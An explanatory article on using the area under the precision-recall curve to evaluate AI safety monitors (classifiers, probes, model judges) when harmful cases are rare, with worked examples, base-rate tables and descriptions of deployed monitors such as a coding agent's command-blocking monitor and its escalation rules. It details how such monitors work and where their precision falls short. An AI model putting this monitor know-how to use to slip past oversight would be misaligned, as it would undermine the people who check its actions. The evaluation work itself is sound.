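# The area under the precision-recall curve for rare high-risk classes in AI safety evaluation

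## Rare high-risk cases, scores and thresholds

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is a number between 0 and 1 that summarises how well a scoring system ranks the cases its users want to find above all others. AI safety teams report it for monitors, which are systems that give a risk score to a prompt, a response or an AI agent's action. A monitor may be a small trained classifier, a guard model (a language model trained to spot unsafe text), a probe (which reads the monitored model's internal activations) or a model judge (a general-purpose language model instructed to grade what it reads). The cases the monitor is meant to catch are called the high-risk class, or positives, and all other cases are negatives.

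Positives are usually rare, and in ordinary chatbot traffic they tend to make up well under 1% of cases. Several common classifier metrics become misleading at that rate. This problem is much of the reason AUPRC is popular, though critics dispute how well AUPRC solves it.

### What happens to a flagged case

What happens after a flag depends on the product. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 runs behind safety classifiers that screen for requests related to dangerous biology. When a classifier flags a request, Opus 5, a model with weaker biological skills, answers it instead, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic applies the same switching to the newer Fable 5.2.

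Monitors for agents have to check actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that checks any command outside a list of safe ones before it runs. If the monitor flags a command, it blocks it, and the agent usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision passes to a human. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026.

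Other monitors are only advisory. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, audited a commercial text-safety service that returns a risk score and a recommended action, ranging from no action to recording the message to immediate intervention.

Most of these arrangements use a threshold, and the monitor flags every case that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more positives but also flags more negatives. Some monitors answer only yes or no, and the wording of their instructions, instead of a threshold, determines how readily they flag cases. For instance, the first stage of the Claude Code monitor is instructed to lean towards blocking, and a slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one flags.

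### How rare the cases are

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of cases that are positive. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages, or one in ten thousand, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% showed signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

Other studies report rates of a similar order. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran classifiers over 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. They found severe "reality distortion potential", where the assistant confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information, in about one conversation in 1,300. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a self-harm rate of 0.05% for WildChat, a public corpus of real chatbot conversations. The highest rate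 comes from a mental-health app. In *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), clinicians read 600 random conversations with a chatbot named Ash and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 1% of them.

| Source | High-risk class | Unit | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible psychosis or mania | Messages | 0.01% |
| OpenAI | Possible psychosis or mania | Weekly users | 0.07% |
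| OpenAI | Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | Messages | 0.03% |
| OpenAI | Suicidal ideation or intent | Messages | 0.05% |
| OpenAI | Explicit suicidal planning or intent | Weekly users | 0.15% |
| Yu and colleagues | Self-harm | WildChat queries | 0.05% |
| Yu and colleagues | Hate or toxicity | WildChat queries | 0.14% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe reality distortion potential | Conversations | 0.076% |
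| Stamatis and colleagues | Suicidal thoughts or self-injury | Mental-health app conversations | 1.0% |

How rare a high-risk case is depends on the unit being scored. On the same ChatGPT traffic, the rate for psychosis or mania is seven times higher per weekly user than per message, so scoring messages and scoring users are different problems. Some risk may not exist at the level of a single message. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes cases where the warning signs appear only when separate conversations are read together.

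Most of these rates come from monitors and include the monitors' mistakes. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, give an example from 1.5 million user turns of 2023 chatbot traffic. Their word list for identity hate aimed at the assistant flagged 0.010% of turns. A model judge then checked 76 of those flags and upheld one. The corrected rate was 0.0002%, fifty times lower. Detectors also miss cases. When the researchers examined 29 turns that neither of their two detectors had flagged, they found four cases of mistreatment. That sample is tiny, but it is enough reason to be wary of any raw count.

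Complete public counts may not exist. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports finding no source with complete data on the yearly number of US conversations in which people seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

The most dangerous kinds of misuse may make up far smaller shares, judging by the available counts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a later scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk for biology, about one in a hundred thousand, and that 757 of those came from Anthropic's own teams. In a separate search for cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, largely from evaluations and training. The first pass selected 9.2 million for a second pass, which found the same four incidents the company already knew about. Neither set is ordinary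 user traffic, so neither gives a base rate for a public chatbot, but both show how many transcripts people now search for such cases.

### Four outcomes, and why accuracy fails

A monitor that either flags a case or lets it through can produce four outcomes. A true positive is a high-risk case it flags, and a false negative is a high-risk case it misses. A false positive is a harmless case it flags, and a true negative is a harmless case it lets through.

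The 600 conversations from the mental-health app provide real counts. The monitor was a model judge that read each conversation four times and flagged it if it found signs of risk in at least three readings, so the score effectively ran from 0 to 4 with a threshold of 3. The clinicians supplied the true labels without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| | High-risk | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 true positives | 5 false positives |
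| Not flagged | 0 false negatives | 589 true negatives |

Three rates come out of this table, and they differ in what they divide by.

- Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of positives that the monitor flags: 6 of 6, or 100%.
- The false positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags: 5 of 594, or 0.8%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive: 6 of 11, or 55%.

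The perfect recall is less trustworthy than it seems. It is based on only six positives, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 100%, and four of the paper's six authors work for the company that makes the app.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the monitor gets right, is the obvious fourth candidate. Here it is 595 of 600 conversations, or 99.2%. A monitor that never flagged anything would miss all six people at risk and still get 594 right, or 99.0%. Accuracy barely separates the two monitors because almost all the cases are true negatives.

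At lower base rates, accuracy can favor a monitor that never flags anything over one that catches most positives. If one case in a thousand is positive, never flagging anything is 99.9% accurate, while a monitor that catches 90% of the positives and wrongly flags 1% of the negatives is 99.0% accurate.

Recall and the false positive rate avoid this because each is calculated from one class alone, so a test can measure recall without any harmless cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command planted among ordinary permission prompts. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Both figures are recalls, so they don't show how often the testers or the monitor would stop a harmless command.

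### The ROC curve and its area

A single threshold gives one recall and one false positive rate. Moving the threshold from the highest score to the lowest gives a series of these pairs. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots them, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical. It starts at the bottom left, where the monitor flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. A good monitor's curve rises steeply before it moves right.

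In an example with six cases, two are positive, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and four are negative, with scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. As the threshold falls past 0.9, recall rises to one half while the false positive rate stays at zero. Past 0.7, the first false positive raises the false positive rate to one quarter. Past 0.6, recall reaches 1. Only negatives remain after that, so the curve of recall against the false positive rate stays flat until the false positive rate reaches 1. The area under this curve is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.875.

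Comparing pairs gives the same number. Two positives and four negatives make eight positive-negative pairs, and the positive has the higher score in seven of them, so the area is 7/8 = 0.875. In general, the ROC area is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The area under the curve measures how well the scores rank cases, regardless of where the threshold is set. In Tuzhykov's audit, the service's risk scores perfectly separated harmful from harmless English messages about gambling harm, for a ROC area of 1.000. But the rule for turning those scores into recommended actions left 14.4% of the harmful messages unflagged.

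### From the base rate to precision

Precision is the rate that a reviewer feels, since it fixes how many of the cases in the queue are worth the time. Unlike the other two rates, it depends directly on how common positives are. The dependence is easy to derive. Write b for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false positive rate, and suppose the monitor sees N cases. Then bN of them are positive, and the monitor flags a share R of those, which makes bRN true positives. The other (1−b)N are negative, and it flags a share F of those, which makes (1−b)FN false positives. Precision is the first count divided by the sum of both, and N cancels:

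precision = b×R / (b×R + (1−b)×F)

Every row of the table uses the same monitor, with R = 0.90 and F = 0.01, and only the traffic changes. The last row uses the share of self-harm that *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports in prompts sampled at OpenAI.

| Base rate | Positives per 100,000 cases | True positives | False positives | Precision |
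|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 500 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 0.91 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 0.48 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 999 | 0.08 |
| 0.04% | 40 | 36 | 1,000 | 0.03 |

The number of false positives barely changes over the bottom three rows, because nearly all the traffic is harmless in each, but the number of true positives falls sharply. For this monitor, false flags outnumber true ones once the base rate drops below about 1.1%, which is higher than every published rate listed above. At OpenAI's rate for psychosis or mania, one message in ten thousand, precision would be under 1%. A service with a million messages a day would then get about 10,000 false flags and 90 true ones daily.

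Test sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases hide how much precision falls when harmful cases are rare. For social engineering, Tuzhykov reports a precision of 95.7% on a balanced set, with a recall of 92.5% and a false positive rate of 4.3%. At a base rate of 1%, the same recall and false positive rate give a precision of about 18%. Tuzhykov's own cautious bound, which allows for sampling error in both rates, is 8.3%. The cases were synthetic and deliberately hard, and a company commissioned the study, so results on live traffic might be better or worse, but precision would still depend on the base rate.

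When positives are rare, cutting the false positive rate usually improves precision more than raising recall does. In Anthropic's figures for the Claude Code monitor, the first stage alone caught 93.4% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but lowered recall to 83%. Anthropic doesn't report precision, and it can't be calculated from these figures because the 52 dangerous actions were hand-picked and the share of dangerous actions in real traffic is unknown. If that share were one in a thousand, precision would be about 1% for the first stage and 17% for the two together.

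When harmful queries are rare, most of a system's refusals may be wrong even if its false positive rate is low. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a system guarding mainly against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of live traffic. Assuming that one query in ten thousand was harmful and that the system caught 90% of those, about 15% of its refusals would be correct.

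Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of a false flag. In Claude Code, a false flag usually makes the agent retry once. The mental-health team chose a cautious threshold because the judge was a first filter, and clinicians then read the flagged conversations that the app's own safety classifier had not also flagged. A monitor that called the police would need a very different standard.

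All five rows of the table have the same recall and false positive rate, so they correspond to the same point on the ROC curve. If the distribution of scores within each class also stays the same, the whole curve and the area under it do not change, even though precision falls from 0.99 to 0.03.

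## What the area under the precision-recall curve measures

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls, and it changes with the base rate. AUPRC is the area under this curve. It is easy to compute but harder to interpret, partly because a useless monitor's score differs from one dataset to the next.

### Building the curve from a ranked list

The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves down a list of cases sorted by score from highest to lowest, one case at a time. At each rank, precision and recall are calculated from the counts of positives and negatives flagged so far. The table shows this for ten cases, with positives at ranks 1, 3 and 6. It omits the scores because only their order matters.

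| Rank | Case | True positives | False positives | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Negative | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Positive | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Negative | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Negative | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 6 | Positive | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | Negative | 3 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 8 | Negative | 3 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
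| 9 | Negative | 3 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 10 | Negative | 3 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Recall goes on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical. As the threshold falls, each newly flagged negative moves the curve straight down, because recall stays the same while the number of flagged cases grows. Each newly flagged positive moves the curve to the right and, unless precision is already 1, up. This gives the curve a sawtooth shape. The curve always ends at the base rate, here 0.30, because the lowest threshold flags everything.

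The curve is least stable at its left end. If the top two cases in the table swapped places, precision at rank 1 would fall from 1 to 0. Boyd, Eng and Page describe the high variance of precision at low recall as a major difficulty in constructing these curves in *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve*.

The ROC curve for the same ranking uses the same counts. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) proves that on a fixed dataset each point on one curve matches exactly one point on the other, except where recall is zero. In the ten cases, the three positives rank above seven, six and four of the seven negatives, so the ROC area is 17/21 = 0.810.

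### The area as an average

The usual estimate of AUPRC is average precision. It is the mean of the precision values at the ranks where positives appear:

average precision = (1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.722

The precision values at the other seven ranks don't enter the average directly. A negative lowers the result only if at least one positive ranks below it, so the four negatives at the bottom of the list have no effect.

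The widely used Python library scikit-learn computes the same quantity in a slightly different form. The documentation for scikit-learn's *average_precision_score* defines it as a sum over thresholds, in which each precision P is weighted by the rise in recall R since the previous threshold:

average precision = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

In the example, recall rises by one third at each positive and stays flat at each negative, so the sum equals the mean of the precisions at the three positives. The sum and the mean can differ when several cases share a score, because a threshold then includes the whole tied group at once and the sum uses the precision after the entire group is included.

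Average precision estimates an area that is defined for the whole population of cases, of which the dataset is a sample. Write F(R) for the false positive rate at the threshold where recall is R, and b for the base rate. Substituting into the formula for precision and integrating over recall gives

AUPRC = ∫₀¹ b×R / (b×R + (1−b)×F(R)) dR

Boyd, Eng and Page write the AUPRC integral as the expected precision when the threshold is set at the score of a randomly drawn positive. Average precision is the mean of these precisions over the positives in the dataset.

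The ROC area also averages over these thresholds. It equals 1 minus the mean false positive rate at the positives' scores (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*). In the ten-case ranking, those rates are 0, 1/7 and 3/7, so their mean is 4/21 and the ROC area is 1 − 4/21, or 0.810 again. The precision-recall area instead averages precision at the same three thresholds.

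### A reviewer working down the list

Average precision comes from research on search engines, where it long lacked an interpretation in terms of user behavior. *A new interpretation of average precision* (Robertson, 2008) proposed one based on a user who reads down a list of search results and stops at a relevant one. If the user is equally likely to stop at any relevant result, average precision is the expected precision at that point.

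For a monitor, the reader is a reviewer who starts with the highest-scoring case and works down. In the ten-case ranking, the reviewer stops after one, three or six cases, with equal probability. At those points, 100%, 67% and 50% of the cases read are positive, for an average of 72.2%.

Robertson admits that the model is naive, since people probably stop early more often than late. If everyone stopped at the first relevant result, the right measure would be 1 divided by its rank, which is 1.0 for this ranking. Safety reviewers are also unlikely to stop at a randomly chosen positive. They may stop when the queue is empty or the shift ends. The model is still useful for seeing that the arithmetic gives every positive the same weight, however far down the list it is.

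Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, accept that the area is the expected precision when recall varies uniformly, but argue that even then nothing justifies taking the arithmetic mean of precisions, since each has a different denominator. Suppose three reviewers read the ten-case list separately, and each stops at a different positive. Together they read 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 cases, of which 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, or 60%, are positive, but the average precision is 72.2%. Flach and Kull argue that precision belongs on a harmonic scale. The harmonic mean of the three precisions is 66.7%.

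This is a good reason not to treat AUPRC as a forecast of how much of the reviewers' time will be well spent. It is a weaker objection to using AUPRC to rank monitors on one dataset, although Flach and Kull report that the area can favor models with a lower expected F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall).

### What the number does not tell an operator

An operator usually runs a monitor at one threshold and sees the precision at that threshold. AUPRC averages precision over many thresholds, including some the operator would never use. In the ten-case ranking, the AUPRC is 0.722, but no threshold has that precision. An operator who must catch all three positives gets a precision of 0.50 at best, while one who needs to catch only the first can get 1.00.

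A probe can have a good area under the curve and still be far from a usable alarm, as a robotics experiment shows. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) studied OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the robot's successes from 57 in 100 attempts to 17. They then trained probes on the model's activations to recognize the steps shortly before a failure. On steps from the failed attempts, the best probe had a ROC area of 0.972 and an AUPRC of 0.352.

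Neither number measures how often the alarm would sound in normal use. The researchers set the threshold so that 5% of the scores from runs with a clear view exceeded it, and on those same runs the probe started 3.32 warnings per attempt. Some of the warnings may have been justified, because the robot also failed fairly often with a clear view. But an operator would probably find several interruptions per attempt hard to tolerate. The probe's areas may also be inflated, because the training and test runs shared tasks, starting positions and a random seed.

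AUPRC depends only on the order of the monitor's scores. Dividing every score by a thousand would leave an AUPRC of 0.722 unchanged, although anyone reading the scores as probabilities would draw very different conclusions. An AUPRC of 0.722 also doesn't mean that a flagged case has a 72.2% chance of being positive, or that 72.2% of the monitor's verdicts are correct.

The area under the precision-recall curve is the probability of getting a positive when we pick a positive at random, then draw a case at random from those ranked at or above it, including the positive itself. In the ten-case ranking, this probability is 0.722. Nobody running a monitor makes a decision that resembles these two draws.

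### The score of a random ranking

A monitor that assigns scores at random flags positives and negatives at the same rate, so F(R) = R and precision equals the base rate b at every threshold. The curve is a flat line at height b, and the area under it is also b. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give this area as 0.5 for a balanced dataset and 0.09 when negatives outnumber positives ten to one. The ROC area of a random ranking is 0.5 in both cases.

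An AUPRC is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate. A score of 0.30 is poor when 25% of the cases are positive, because random scores would get about 0.25. When 0.1% are positive, 0.30 is about 300 times the random score and indicates a strong ranking. In Mahato and Ren's experiment, a weaker method of reading the same model's activations had a ROC area of 0.585, not far above chance, and an AUPRC of 0.035. This suggests that random scores would get a few hundredths at most, so the best probe's 0.352 is much stronger than it looks.

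The base rate only approximates the average precision expected from a random ranking. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, listed all ten ways of placing two positives among five cases. Their mean average precision is 0.593, well above the base rate of 0.40. The mean is higher because average precision uses the precision only at ranks held by positives, and each positive is included in the precision at its own rank. At rank 1, for instance, precision enters the average only if the case there is positive, in which case it equals 1.

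Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, derived an exact formula. For a full ranking of N cases with m positives, it becomes

expected average precision = (m−1)/(N−1) + (N−m)/(N(N−1)) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

For ten cases with three positives, a random ranking has an expected average precision of 0.450, so the example's 0.722 should be compared with 0.450 rather than with the base rate of 0.30. A random ranking would also score 0.722 or more about 9% of the time, in 11 of the 120 ways to place three positives among ten cases.

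Bestgen found that the base rate is within 0.01 of the exact average precision expected by chance when a dataset has at least 600 cases, and recommends it as an excellent approximation for datasets of that size. The approximation can still be poor when positives are very rare, because 0.01 may be several times the base rate. With 10 positives among 10,000 cases, the base rate is 0.001, but the exact formula gives 0.0019. Compared with the base rate, a monitor with an average precision of 0.002 would appear to be twice as good as chance when it was performing at about chance level.

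### The part of the plot no ranking can reach

Some combinations of precision and recall are impossible, however bad the monitor is. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with 100 positives and 200 negatives. A monitor can have a recall of 0.2 and a precision of 0.2 by flagging 20 positives and 80 negatives. It can also reach a recall of 0.5 at the same precision by flagging 50 positives and all 200 negatives. A recall of 0.6 at that precision would require 240 false positives, but there are only 200 negatives.

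The general limit follows from the same argument. False positives are at their most numerous when the monitor flags every negative, which means a false positive rate of 1. Putting F = 1 into the formula for precision gives the lowest possible precision at each recall:

precision ≥ b×R / (b×R + 1 − b)

Every point below this line is out of reach. The line itself belongs to the worst possible ranking, which puts all the negatives above all the positives. Integrating along it gives the lowest attainable area:

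lowest AUPRC = 1 + (1−b) × ln(1−b) / b

The lowest possible area under the precision-recall curve is 0.307 at a base rate of 50% and 0.005 at 1%. For small base rates, this minimum is close to half the base rate, or half the score of a random classifier.

| Base rate | Lowest attainable area | Random ranking, large dataset | A score of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.307 | 0.50 | Impossible |
| 25% | 0.137 | 0.25 | 1.2 times random |
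| 10% | 0.052 | 0.10 | 3 times random |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.01 | 30 times random |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 300 times random |

On a balanced test set, a monitor that ranked every harmful case below every harmless one would still get an AUPRC of 0.307. When only one case in a thousand is harmful, the minimum possible AUPRC is close enough to zero to ignore, and the score of a random ranking is the relevant baseline.

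The minimum average precision depends on the number of positives as well as the base rate. In the ten-case example, the worst order puts the positives at ranks 8, 9 and 10, which gives an average precision of (1/8 + 2/9 + 3/10) / 3 = 0.216. The formula for the minimum area gives 0.168 at the same base rate.

### Joining the points

A dataset yields a finite number of points, so drawing a curve requires a rule for what lies between them. On a ROC plot, a straight line between two points is correct because an operator can reach any point on it by choosing randomly between the two thresholds. Suppose a monitor has thresholds A and B, and the operator tosses a fair coin for each case to decide which to apply. The expected numbers of true and false positives are then halfway between those of A and B. The total numbers of positives and negatives are fixed, so the expected recall and false positive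 rate are also halfway. A weighted coin reaches the other points on the line.

Using a weighted coin to choose between two thresholds gives intermediate values of precision and recall, but these don't fall on a straight line because precision divides true positives by the number of flagged cases, which changes with the threshold. In Davis and Goadrich's example, with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, threshold A flags 5 positives and 5 negatives, and threshold B flags 10 positives and 30 negatives. Moving from A to B adds five false positives for each extra true positive.

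| True positives | False positives | Recall | Correct precision | Precision on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (A) | 5 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 7 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.318 | 0.400 |
| 8 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.286 | 0.350 |
| 9 | 25 | 0.45 | 0.265 | 0.300 |
| 10 (B) | 30 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Their rule is to interpolate the counts and then compute precision from them. Let TP and FP stand for the numbers of true and false positives at each threshold, and let s = (FP_B − FP_A) / (TP_B − TP_A), the number of extra false positives per extra true positive. After x extra true positives,

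recall = (TP_A + x) / all positives

precision = (TP_A + x) / (TP_A + x + FP_A + s×x)

A straight line between two points on the curve overstates precision where precision falls between them and understates it where precision rises. The overstatement can be very large when the points are far apart. Davis and Goadrich describe a dataset with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, on which a model's only known point has recall 0.02 and precision 1. Correct interpolation from that point to the end of the curve gives an area of 0.031, while a straight line gives 0.50.

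This error especially affects monitors that answer only yes or no, because they too have only a single point on the curve. The monitor in the earlier example had 90% recall and a precision of 0.08 at a base rate of 0.1%. If its curve starts at precision 1 and recall 0, straight lines give an area of 0.49, while correct interpolation gives about 0.07.

Davis and Goadrich add one intermediate point for each extra true positive, which is too coarse when hundreds of false positives separate a few true ones. *Area under Precision-Recall Curves for Weighted and Unweighted Data* (Keilwagen, Grosse and Grau, 2014) replaces the steps with an exact integral between adjacent points. The integral gives an area of 0.080 between A and B above, compared with 0.094 for the straight line.

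Average precision applies the precision at the end of each rise in recall to the whole rise, without interpolating between points. If A and B were neighboring thresholds, it would use B's precision of 0.25 and get an area of 0.063 between them. The trapezoid rule, which measures the area under straight lines between points, uses the average of the precisions at the two ends. The two methods therefore disagree whenever precision changes over a rise in recall, and scikit-learn's documentation warns that the trapezoid rule can be too optimistic. The library used linear interpolation until version 0.19.

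The trapezoid rule isn't always the higher of the two. In the ten-case ranking, precision climbs from 0.50 at rank 2 to 0.67 at rank 3, and average precision credits the whole rise with 0.67. Starting from a precision of 1 at zero recall, four methods give four answers for the same ranking:

| Method | Area |
|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.722 |
| Exact interpolation between neighboring ranks | 0.683 |
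| Straight lines between neighboring ranks | 0.678 |
| Straight lines between the highest precisions at each recall | 0.806 |

Boyd, Eng and Page compared methods for estimating the area on simulated scores for which they could calculate the true area. They recommend average precision, straight lines between neighboring ranks, and interpolation that uses the median precision at each recall. They advise against joining the highest precisions, which someone used to ROC curves might try first.

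## The case for preferring it to the ROC area when harm is rare

People usually give three reasons for preferring AUPRC to the ROC area when positives are rare: the ROC area averages over false positive rates too high for anyone to run a monitor at, it doesn't account for precision, and its values for competing monitors are all close to 1. Each reason is partly right, but none shows that choosing by AUPRC gives the better monitor. The two papers people often cite for this argument deal mainly with curves rather than the areas under them.

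### Where the claim comes from

The most often cited source is Davis and Goadrich, who wrote that precision-recall curves "give a more informative picture of an algorithm's performance" on highly skewed datasets, where one class far outnumbers the other. They compared two cancer-detection algorithms that looked close to ideal and about equally good on a ROC plot, but a precision-recall plot showed that both had a lot of room for improvement and that one was clearly better.

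The reason for preferring the precision-recall area is that a large change in the number of false positives barely changes the false positive rate when negatives are plentiful. Suppose a monitor correctly flags 90 positives and wrongly flags 100 of 100,000 negatives. Another 500 false positives would raise its false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.6%, which is hard to see on a ROC plot, but would cut its precision from 47% to 13%.

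Davis and Goadrich proved that if one monitor's ROC curve is nowhere below another's, its precision-recall curve is also nowhere below the other's on the same dataset, and vice versa. Both areas then favor the same monitor, however rare the positives are. The areas can disagree only when the curves cross. Davis and Goadrich did not claim that AUPRC should replace the ROC area on skewed data, and their proof is, if anything, evidence against replacing it.

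They also gave an example of such a disagreement, with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives:

| | ROC area | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Curve I | 0.813 | 0.514 |
| Curve II | 0.875 | 0.038 |

They concluded only that anyone trying to maximize AUPRC should choose curve I. The areas for curve II fit a monitor that spaces the 20 positives evenly among its top 520 cases. Those for curve I roughly fit a monitor that puts ten positives at the very top and scatters the other ten down to about rank 1,500. AUPRC favors curve I regardless of the task. A reviewer with time for ten cases would also prefer curve I's monitor, but a team that has to find all 20 positives would prefer curve II's, because it could stop after about 520 cases instead of 1,500.

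Later papers dropped the distinction between curves and areas. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that call AUPRC the better measure for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The papers cited Davis and Goadrich as the source 144 times.

Saito and Rehmsmeier are a better, though imperfect, source for the claim. They recommend precision-recall plots as the most informative visual tool for imbalanced data, and they attribute the problem with ROC plots to readers misjudging what a low false positive rate means in practice. But they also call the area under the precision-recall curve effective for comparing classifiers. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which presents a method for imbalanced problems such as card fraud, cites them for the stronger statement that this area is more informative than the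 ROC area.

Saito and Rehmsmeier gave researchers good advice in telling them to look at precision, because few people in their field plotted it at the time. Of the 33 genomics studies with large imbalanced datasets that they reviewed, 22 used ROC curves or areas and four used the precision-recall equivalents, three of them alongside ROC. The other ten reported only measures at a single threshold.

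### Most of the ROC axis is unusable

When one case in a thousand is positive, a monitor with perfect recall and a 1% false positive rate produces about ten false flags for each true one. The ratio is worse at every higher false positive rate, and those rates make up 99% of the ROC plot's horizontal axis. A monitor can gain ROC area by improving at false positive rates between 20% and 60%, but on a service with a million messages a day, operating at those rates would flag roughly 200,000 to 600,000 harmless messages daily.

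*Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026), a study of how labeling errors affect training, leaves out the ROC area for this reason and reports average precision and recall at fixed false positive rates. Its justification mentions class imbalance, although positives make up 37% to 65% of each of its three datasets. The objection about unusable thresholds applies at any class balance, but it matters much more when positives are rare.

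Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulation shows how much the ROC area can miss. They drew scores between 0 and 1 for 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives, and repeated this 1,000 times. Two of their simulated classifiers are especially useful here:

- **Crowded top.** Negatives get uniformly random scores, while positives cluster near 1. Plenty of negatives still score very high, so they mix with the positives at the top of the ranking.
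- **Clean top.** Positives get uniformly random scores, while negatives cluster near 0. Many positives score low, but the highest scores belong almost entirely to positives.

Both classifiers have a ROC area of 0.8, but their curves have very different shapes. Saito and Rehmsmeier used beta distributions, which give a simple formula for the false positive rate F at each recall R:

crowded top: F = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/4)

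clean top: F = R⁴

Putting these into the AUPRC integral gives the areas below. The last column extends the simulation to a base rate closer to that of real chatbot traffic.

| | ROC area | AUPRC, equal classes | AUPRC, ten negatives per positive | AUPRC, base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded top | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.003 |
| Clean top | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.12 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, the classifier that ranks few harmless cases near the top has about 40 times the AUPRC of the one that ranks many there. A safety team that can review only a few hundred cases a day would notice the difference immediately, but the ROC area does not show it.

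This is a good argument against relying on the full ROC area, but it isn't an argument for AUPRC in particular. The ROC curve already shows that at a false positive rate of 1%, the crowded-top classifier has a recall of 4% and the clean-top one has 32%. A partial ROC area, which counts only the part of the curve below some maximum false positive rate, would also separate the two classifiers. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses this measure, and notes that recall at a low false positive rate can matter more than the ROC area in high-stakes settings where monitoring is costly.

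AUPRC has a practical advantage over these alternatives because nobody has to choose a cutoff. Cutoffs also need enough data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports its probes' recall at a 1% false positive rate, but leaves the entry blank for any dataset with fewer than 100 negatives, because a single false positive would exceed the limit. A cutoff of 0.1% would need at least 1,000 negatives.

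But using AUPRC implies a similar choice. The base rate of the test set determines how quickly precision falls as false positives accumulate, and so how much each part of the ranking contributes to the area. An operator who knows the largest tolerable false positive rate has no reason to let that weighting depend on the test set's base rate.

### Precision is what reviewers and users notice

The crowded-top classifier also illustrates the second complaint. At a recall of 50%, it finds 500 of the 1,000 positives. It also flags 160 negatives if there are 1,000 of them and 1,600 if there are 10,000, so precision falls from about 75% to about 25%. Saito and Rehmsmeier point out that both results are the same point on the ROC curve.

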